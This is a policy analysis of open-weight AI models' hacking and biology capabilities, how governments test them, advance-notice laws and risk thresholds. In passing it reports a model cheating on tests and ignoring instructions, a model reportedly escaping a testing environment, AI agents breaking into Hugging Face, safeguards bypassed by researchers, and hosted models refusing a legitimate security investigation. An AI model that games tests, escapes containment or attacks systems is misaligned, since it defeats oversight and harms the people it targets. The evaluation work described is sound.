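Zero Energy requires a long attack on a whole network, the kind of task on which open-weight models trailed furthest in July. The best guess is therefore around April 2027, possibly as early as January. OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra, so every date would be somewhat later if counted from its public release.

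Almost three months of the lag had already passed when AISI published its result. That left about one month before open models would catch up if the lag is four months, or about four months if it is seven. Officials may have known sooner, because OpenAI had warned before releasing the model that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

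The projection assumes that open-weight models will trail closed ones by a fairly constant lag, but they might not be able to replicate a sudden jump. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate of the lag whether open-weight models would replicate those advances.

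Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's findings support theirs. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. However, starting from a published fix is easier than discovering a new flaw, and by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks.

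GPT-6 Astra was another large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category. Z.ai largely caught up with one jump in about five months, but that is limited evidence that anyone will do the same with the next.

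Unreleased models also make the true gap hard to measure. Raschka notes that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to those models would have more warning than the table implies. It could also have less warning, because an open-weight developer may already have trained a model that matches GPT-6 Astra without publishing it, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

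Another reason for caution is that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). If the people who built the test misjudged when a closed model would beat it, a forecast of the month when an open-weight model will do so deserves little trust.

AISI could check the projection before April 2027 by running the best open-weight models on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that network in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months implies that an open-weight model should be able to complete it by November 2026. If the best ones still can't get all the way through after that, the lag for whole-network attacks is longer than seven months, and open-weight models will probably take until after April 2027 to beat Zero Energy.

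## Who gathers the evidence

Government testers had already run part of that check. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. The model was then available only through Moonshot's own service, and the company had promised to publish the weights within days. The test gave both governments some warning but left a lot out. Officials have to get the rest from developers, independent researchers, companies that host models or rent out computers, incident reports and intelligence agencies.

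### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two bodies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI describes the procedure in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, with 16 per flaw. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

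The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 could score 32% on ExploitBench without taking over a single target because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. The step counts can also mislead because, as the trade publication TechInformed points out, the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

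Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Moonshot matched Mythos Preview's April success in less than four months, slightly faster than AISI's estimate of the lag, although one success is weak evidence. If the true rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried ten similar undefended networks would have a 65% chance of getting through at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

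Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, though the public versions keep them on. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities. It exaggerates the difference in what a malicious customer could get from them, because Kimi K3 complied and the public US models often refuse.

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the US models are unnamed, so the gap cannot be converted into months. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given ExploitBench scores for named models: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 looks only slightly behind Opus 4.8, though the two sets of results may not be comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier set and 24.4% in the later one.

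### What "preliminary" left out

AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests, which they put down to the way Moonshot hosted the model. This weakened CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3. CAISI normally calculates that score from several benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI finds the values that best fit the results under this formula:

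P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would have a 91% chance of solving the same task. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the others and reflected one skill on one piece of software. The assessment includes no results from AISI's narrow cyber tasks, none on biology, and none for a version fine-tuned for attacks.

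Moonshot then released the weights, which removed the hosting problem. AISI and CAISI updated their page on 12 August but still called the assessment preliminary. By early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications included a newer assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 but no fuller one of Kimi K3. (NIST calls the centre CAISSI in its latest entries.) CAISI seems to have moved on to the next model. AISI had said in July that it would run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

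### Testing a hosted model and testing the weights

Testers can question a hosted model, give it tools, run it on a simulated network and check whether its safeguards hold. If the developer cooperates, they can also test it with some safeguards off. But the developer, which controls the service, can limit how fast testers work, change the model between tests or read their questions, which is a problem when the questions are secret.

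Once a model's weights are available, evaluators can run it themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud-based servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a set-up error had weakened the model. Small set-up choices affect the results. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The company that hosts a model can also affect its accuracy, and in 2026 Artificial Analysis launched an index to track this for open-weight models.

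Testers who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals, fine-tune it for a harmful task, and repeat the test on the same files years later. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals in place. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't sound malicious. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts.

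Models of this size also need expensive hardware. In March 2026, NIST asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI's national security evaluations. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that vendors would have to host the models rapidly. A government that already has the weights may therefore still have to wait for hardware to run them.

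The testing bodies also have blind spots. They depend on the goodwill of closed-model developers for any access before release, which gives them a reason to be tactful in public. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. All four open-weight models that NIST lists CAISI as having assessed in 2026 come from China. An American open-weight model could be just as dangerous, but the public would not learn that from the list.

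### What developers know, and who can check it

Only the developer knows what it trained a model on, how earlier versions performed and what it plans to publish next. It can also choose what to disclose. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI keeps private.

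Z.ai was more forthcoming about GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Such a warning is useful to a government, but it also advertises the model and doesn't show that the controls worked. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic benefits from this result, but anyone with the weights can check the GLM-5.3 findings.

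Some of what developers report is harder to check. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) describes how Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3's successor. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could verify its figures until the weights were public. After the release, outsiders could measure how well the model attacked software and fine-tune it to see how quickly the skill came back, but they still couldn't tell what Moonshot had removed from the training data.

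Independent researchers can work faster than governments and try methods that official testers haven't thought of. Artificial Analysis published general benchmark results for the hosted Kimi K3 on 17 July, six days before AISI and CAISI published theirs. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that some of its success came from cheating. A tester who counts correct answers without checking how the model got them can overestimate its skill.

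Before release, independent researchers get only the access that the developer grants, and some of them hope to sell the developer their services. After an open-weight release, they need hardware but not the developer's permission. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all published tests of GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that the Japanese testers found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Open weights make it much easier for one group to check another's findings, but by then anyone can misuse the model.

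### Biology

Governments have published much less evidence on biology than on hacking. One reason is that testers learn within hours whether an attack works on a simulated network, but testing a biological protocol may take weeks in a laboratory, and nobody can safely test the most dangerous protocols.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models' chemistry and biology skills in stages. It asks them more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology ones. The institute also asks models to write laboratory protocols, which an AI grader scores out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. To validate the scores, the institute had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models now beat the experts on the questions and can write feasible protocols,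 but they still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use) from start to finish.

These results combine many unnamed models, so they give no figure for any particular open-weight model. Outsiders also have to take the results largely on trust, because the institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret.

CAISI published biology results for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which answered more sensitive biological questions than US models did, and in more detail. CAISI states that the test did not measure accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would count against the model as much as a correct one. A government deciding whether to restrict weights also needs to know whether the answers would work.

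Independent groups fill part of this gap. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the service's biological content filter off. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, and its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models. The most cautious model refused almost all dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

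CAISI is also drawing on outside expertise, and the contractor Signature Science announced that CAISI had selected it to help test what models can do in chemistry and biology. Common methods are still being developed. In November 2026, NIST opened a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; NIST list of publications). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report their own results, covering what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results influenced its decisions. If developers adopted it, officials could at least judge which results to rely on.

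### Evidence about use

Tests can't show who is using a model or what for, but hosting platforms have some of this information. CAISI used Hugging Face's public counts to show that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Hugging Face's private records could show more, such as which accounts downloaded a model early, but a government would need the company's cooperation or a legal order to get them. A platform that depends on developers' trust has little reason to volunteer such records.

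Licence terms can help a developer learn who some of its model's users are. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot, which can then find out who they are. Firms that run the model only for internal use don't need one.

Cloud providers know which customers rent enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. They could help a government find out whether a particular customer was behind an attack. But the same chips have many ordinary uses, and providers promise their customers privacy, so a government can learn little about misuse from rental records alone. An attacker with its own data centre wouldn't appear in them.

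Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm, but they depend on victims who may prefer not to disclose a break-in. They can also record benefits. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Tests can also cause incidents. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a US security firm found Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government testing environment.

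Intelligence agencies may be able to learn what a foreign developer is keeping unreleased or which model a hostile group is using, but they can rarely publish their evidence without exposing how they got it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has given Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a role in its new Super Intelligence Force.

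A dispute over Kimi K3 shows why that matters. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder, the joint test supports the accusation about Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would be good at most things and weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 was. But a model would show the same pattern if its developer had put less effort into training it to hack. A capability test can't settle the question. Company logs or intelligence might, but a government that restricted a model on secret evidence would be asking the developer, the courts and its allies to trust it.

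## Advance notice of a release

AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 before anyone could download it because Moonshot chose to host the model first and announced that the weights would follow. No American or British law required either step. A government that doesn't want to rely on a developer's choices can require companies to notify officials about a model in advance. The American notification duties written so far cover hosted and open-weight models in the same terms and give little reliable warning that weights are about to be released.

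### What a duty has to specify

Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 February, finishes on 1 May, offers it as a hosted service from 1 June and publishes the weights on 1 July. A duty to notify the government could apply at any of these points. A report at the start of training gives five months' warning, but nobody yet knows how capable the model will be, and the developer may not have decided whether to publish it. A report on completion gives two months' warning and can include test results. A report at the hosted launch gives one month, and a report at publication gives none. The EU's two-week notification deadline runs from a compute threshold, so it usually falls early in this sequence.

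A reporting duty suited to open weights needs two reports, one when training ends and another a fixed number of days before the developer publishes the weights. The law also has to name publication of the weights as a separate trigger. If it refers only to "release", a developer that reports a hosted launch on 1 June may have met the duty, and could then publish the weights, which is irreversible, on 1 July without further notice.

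Requiring notice from whoever intends to publish the weights is safer than requiring it from the developer, because a company that buys or licenses the weights might be the one to publish them. Requiring notice every time someone fine-tunes a public model and uploads the result would create too much paperwork for officials, so a sensible rule would exempt people who do this unless they add a great deal of training.

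Before a release, officials need to know the planned date, the licence and the results of dangerous-capability tests, including tests on a version of the model deliberately trained to be harmful. OpenAI ran tests of this kind for gpt-oss. A copy of the weights would be even more useful, because testers could then train a harmful version themselves.

The right notice period depends on the risk being tested. Testers can produce partial hacking results within days, as they did for Kimi K3, but laboratory checks on biology take weeks. Two weeks' notice would allow little more than a basic hacking test. Ninety days would allow far more testing but would put the developer at a real disadvantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and an extra 90 days would have more than doubled that gap.

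Lawmakers also have to decide whether a developer must wait during the notice period or may publish at any time. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and generally wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead if officials have done nothing. Under a licensing system, a developer would need approval before release, so an overworked agency could block a release by failing to answer.

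### Federal reporting under the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 created the first American reporting duty. Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their current and planned training of dual-use models, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour.

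The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president act to ensure American industry can supply the national defense, including by demanding information from companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, therefore had to link AI models to military supply. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that arms and cybersecurity companies will build these models into their products, so the government needs to know how reliable and secure the models are and what adversaries could do with them. The power BIS used let it collect information but gave it no say over whether a company published its weights.

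On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system. Any US person or company carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning one within six months, would have to notify BIS by email every quarter. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second would also have to report.

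In the example above, a company that had settled its plans by the 15 January deadline would have given five and a half months' notice of publication. If it had settled them a week after that deadline, its first notice would have been due on 15 April and its detailed answers on 15 May at the earliest. Answers on 15 May would still have left BIS more than six weeks before publication.

A company could have planned, trained and published a model between two quarterly reporting deadlines. A cluster at the reporting threshold, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, needs 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

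Publishing a model's weights would not have triggered a report under the proposal either. BIS's list of required topics included who owned the weights and how they were protected, but not whether the company planned to release them. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have added that question. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis observed that the proposal treated open and closed models alike, and that the reports would have given the government the data it needed to decide which models to restrict. The reports would have served as the evidence-gathering step of NTIA's process, though only for models above the threshold. Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds at all in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

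The system never went into operation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November 2024. President Trump rescinded the underlying order two months later. According to Özcan and colleagues, no enforceable federal framework specifically governed open-weight models as of July 2025. A later president could order similar reporting, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. The federal review of new models that began in 2026 is voluntary.

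### California and New York

State laws impose the main existing duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

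Under this law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both hosted services and downloads. A developer that releases open weights without first offering a hosted service must therefore publish a report, but it can publish the report and the weights at the same time.

If the developer hosts the model before releasing its weights, the report is due when the hosted version launches. The law appears to require no second report when the weights are released, because by then the model is neither new nor substantially modified. In the example, Californian officials would get a month's notice only because the developer happened to host the model first, and the report wouldn't have to mention the planned release of the weights.

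Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers may leave out the risk from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This avoids some of the moving-baseline problem in NTIA's test, because a developer can't excuse its model's dangerous advice by showing that another chatbot gives it too.

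These large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Since companies often use a model internally before they release it, these summaries are the closest thing in the law to early warning. Officials can learn of a dangerous capability from them without learning whether anyone plans to publish the weights.

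None of this applies to an open-weight model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however capable it is. The legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier New York State Senate draft required large developers to complete their safety duties, such as implementing a written safety protocol, before deployment. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), uses California's wording, "before, or concurrently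 with", so it has the same gap.

New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, or pay $1,000 for each day it fails to. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. Publishing weights doesn't transfer ownership, so it wouldn't trigger a renewal. The register therefore gives officials a contact at each developer but no advance notice of a release. Registration was open by mid-November, and the attorney general had announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

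New York could change the timing of notice without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation if they would promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring, for example, 30 days' notice before weights are public seems to fit that power, although a developer might challenge it in court. Congress could override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one House proposal from June to do so, which had not become law by early December.

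### When the developer hosts a model first

Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives everyone with an account advance notice of the release. This works across borders and needs no legislation. It also lets independent researchers test the model, whereas a confidential notice would reach only officials.

Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives useful notice only if the developer says that it will publish them. Otherwise the model looks like any other closed model, and testers have no reason to hurry. The developer also decides how long this period lasts. Moonshot allowed a matter of days for Kimi K3, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, while Mistral put Mixtral 8x7B straight onto BitTorrent. A company may delay publication to earn money from exclusive hosting, but that incentive weakens when a rival is about to publish something better.

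Testers can also learn less from a hosted model than from its weights, and the developer might later publish files that differ from the version it hosted. Testers should therefore repeat at least some of their tests after the release.

A government could make the practice mandatory by requiring a minimum hosted period. Özcan and colleagues would go further and make publication depend on credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. They point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, which is some reason to distrust voluntary practice. A university that can't afford to host a large model could instead give the weights to a testing body. Under both state laws, sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so early testing wouldn't trigger the transparency report.

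### Objections and replies

Small developers worry about the paperwork. BIS expected its system to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. This would be a small burden for a company able to pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but a more serious one for efficient open-weight developers if governments lowered the threshold to include them. California and New York partly address this by asking less of companies with revenue under $500 million and reserving their civil penalties for larger ones. As a result, a start-up could publish a powerful model without the required report and face no fine under either law. A one-page notice with a date and test results would take little enough work to require from every developer above the threshold.

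Companies also fear leaks. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to disclose such reports, and both states exempt their confidential safety reports from public-records requests. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange these reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Every additional recipient adds some risk, even on a secure platform. But an open-weight developer has less to lose than a closed one because it is about to give away the weights anyway. Its main secrets are the release date and the training methods, and a notice can leave out the methods.

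The objection that these duties don't reach abroad is harder to answer. The BIS proposal covered US companies, including their foreign branches, and people in the United States, but the strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from China. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, which might include a Chinese model on a server in Manhattan. Collecting a fine from a developer with no American office would be difficult, though. China's export registration could give the Chinese government advance notice without giving the US government any. American duties would still reveal what American closed models can do, and so what foreign open-weight models may do some months later. To learn of a foreign release itself, governments elsewhere would depend on hosting sites, announcements and intelligence.

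Advance notice can help against cyber risks even if officials have no power to delay a release, because a software company that knew when a model like GLM-5.3 was coming could hurry its security updates. Testing bodies could book hardware, and officials could ask the developer to wait. For a model that helps people make biological weapons, there may be no comparable fix available in two weeks, so notice alone offers much less protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have given officials the power to delay releases, while overriding state AI laws.

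### Lead time and consequence

| Source of notice | Status in December 2026 | Warning before weights are public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey under Executive Order 14110 | Sent in January 2024; order rescinded in January 2025 | Depended on what each company had planned when it answered | Information for BIS; no power to delay |
| BIS proposal | Never took effect | Usually months; possibly none for a fast run planned between deadlines | Detailed questions, with answers due in 30 days; no power to delay |
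| California's SB 53 | In force | None if weights come out at launch; otherwise the length of the hosted period | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that don't report; no power to delay |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California, unless the state adds a notice period by regulation | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, for large developers; no express power to delay |
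| Hosted-first release | Voluntary | Days or weeks, as the developer chooses | Anyone can test the hosted model; no penalty for skipping this step |

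## Setting the threshold for action

Early tests and advance notice help only if officials know what result would lead them to act. If they start discussing this only after a worrying result, they may have just days to decide before the release. NTIA wanted the government to settle as much as possible beforehand.

### NTIA's portfolio of risk cases

NTIA recommended that the government keep a portfolio of risk cases, each describing one way future open-weight models might cause harm. The portfolio should include unlikely harms. Each case should list indicators, thresholds, and responses that could reduce the risk.

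The appendix to NTIA's report works through one case as a template. NTIA did not mean its thresholds as recommendations. The risk in this case is that AI models let more people make a weapon, and let them do it in smaller teams. This makes it more likely that a malicious person inside the United States will make one and use it.

The case has two indicators, each with four levels. One is how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help. The other is how easily that person can get the materials. To find the current levels, experts would test the best open and closed models. They would judge how much a model helps, what equipment the work needs, and whether the model finds ways to use materials that are easier to buy.

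The responsible agency then looks up the two levels in a grid. In the version below, "weights" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
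|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
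| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose experts find that a person with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with a language model and materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The agency should consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If it regulates the materials heavily, the case moves to the bottom row, where no further action is needed if making the weapon still takes a master's degree. If a later model enables a hobbyist to make the weapon, the only option left in that row is to restrict the models. Controls on materials can therefore postpone a restriction on weights, but only while the weapon still takes advanced training to make.

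The agency can use the grid only if it knows which square applies. In practice, testers might think it fairly unlikely, but possible, that a hobbyist could succeed. NTIA did not specify how sure they would have to be.

### How sure the government has to be

Let p be the probability that publishing a model would cause serious marginal harm, meaning serious harm beyond what people could already do without it. Let C be the cost of restricting the model needlessly, and L the loss from missing a real danger. A government that restricts the model wastes C with probability 1 − p. A government that allows it loses L with probability p. Restriction is the better choice when

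pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above. B includes only what the treatment improves, so L should include only the harm a ban would prevent. If a ban would prevent only half the harm because foreign developers would publish similar models anyway, L should include only that half.

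In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so p is 10% before testing. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 80/170 chance of being dangerous, or about 47%. It clears 20 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones, so a cleared model still has a 20/830 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%.

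| Evidence | Probability of danger | If L = 9C (restrict above 10%) | If L = 50C (restrict above about 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Exactly at the threshold | Restrict |
| Test flags the model | 47% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Test clears the model | 2.4% | Allow | Restrict |

If missing a dangerous model causes nine times the loss of a needless restriction (C), the test result should decide whether to restrict a model. Restricting every flagged model is worthwhile even though more than half are harmless, because the 90 needless restrictions cause a loss of 90C, while the 80 correct ones prevent a loss of 80 × 9C = 720C.

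This test can change the government's decision only if L, the harm from a missed danger, is between about 1.1 and 40 times C. If L is fifty times C, the government should restrict the model whatever the result. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to affect what the doctor does.

A better test would help the developers of harmless models. If it caught 90% of dangerous models, a cleared model would have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and the government could allow publication even at L = 50C. Developers who want to publish very capable models therefore have a reason to support thorough testing, including tests on versions fine-tuned for harm.

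Some writers treat L as so large that C hardly matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction. This position rules out releasing a model known to have that capability, but officials must still decide how much doubt to accept about whether a model has it.

Nobody can estimate p, C or L precisely for a new AI model. Regulators in some other industries can set numerical limits, such as American aviation guidance that allows at most one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for decisions to depend on them alone. They recommend using risk estimates to help choose a capability threshold in advance, then relying mainly on capability tests when a model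 arrives. In NTIA's example, officials would use rough values of C and L to decide which squares of the grid justify a restriction and how strong the evidence for a square has to be.

### What belongs in C

C includes the research, competition and privacy that would be lost to a needless restriction. It also includes lost security, as Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows.

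Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the attack data and the credentials it referenced never left the company.

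People drew different policy lessons from the incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited it as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open models let the company work without asking anyone's permission, though his business is built on open models. But in its own disclosure, the company wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) uses the case to argue against an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models. However, Uren also expects open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack soon, which would increase L as well as C.

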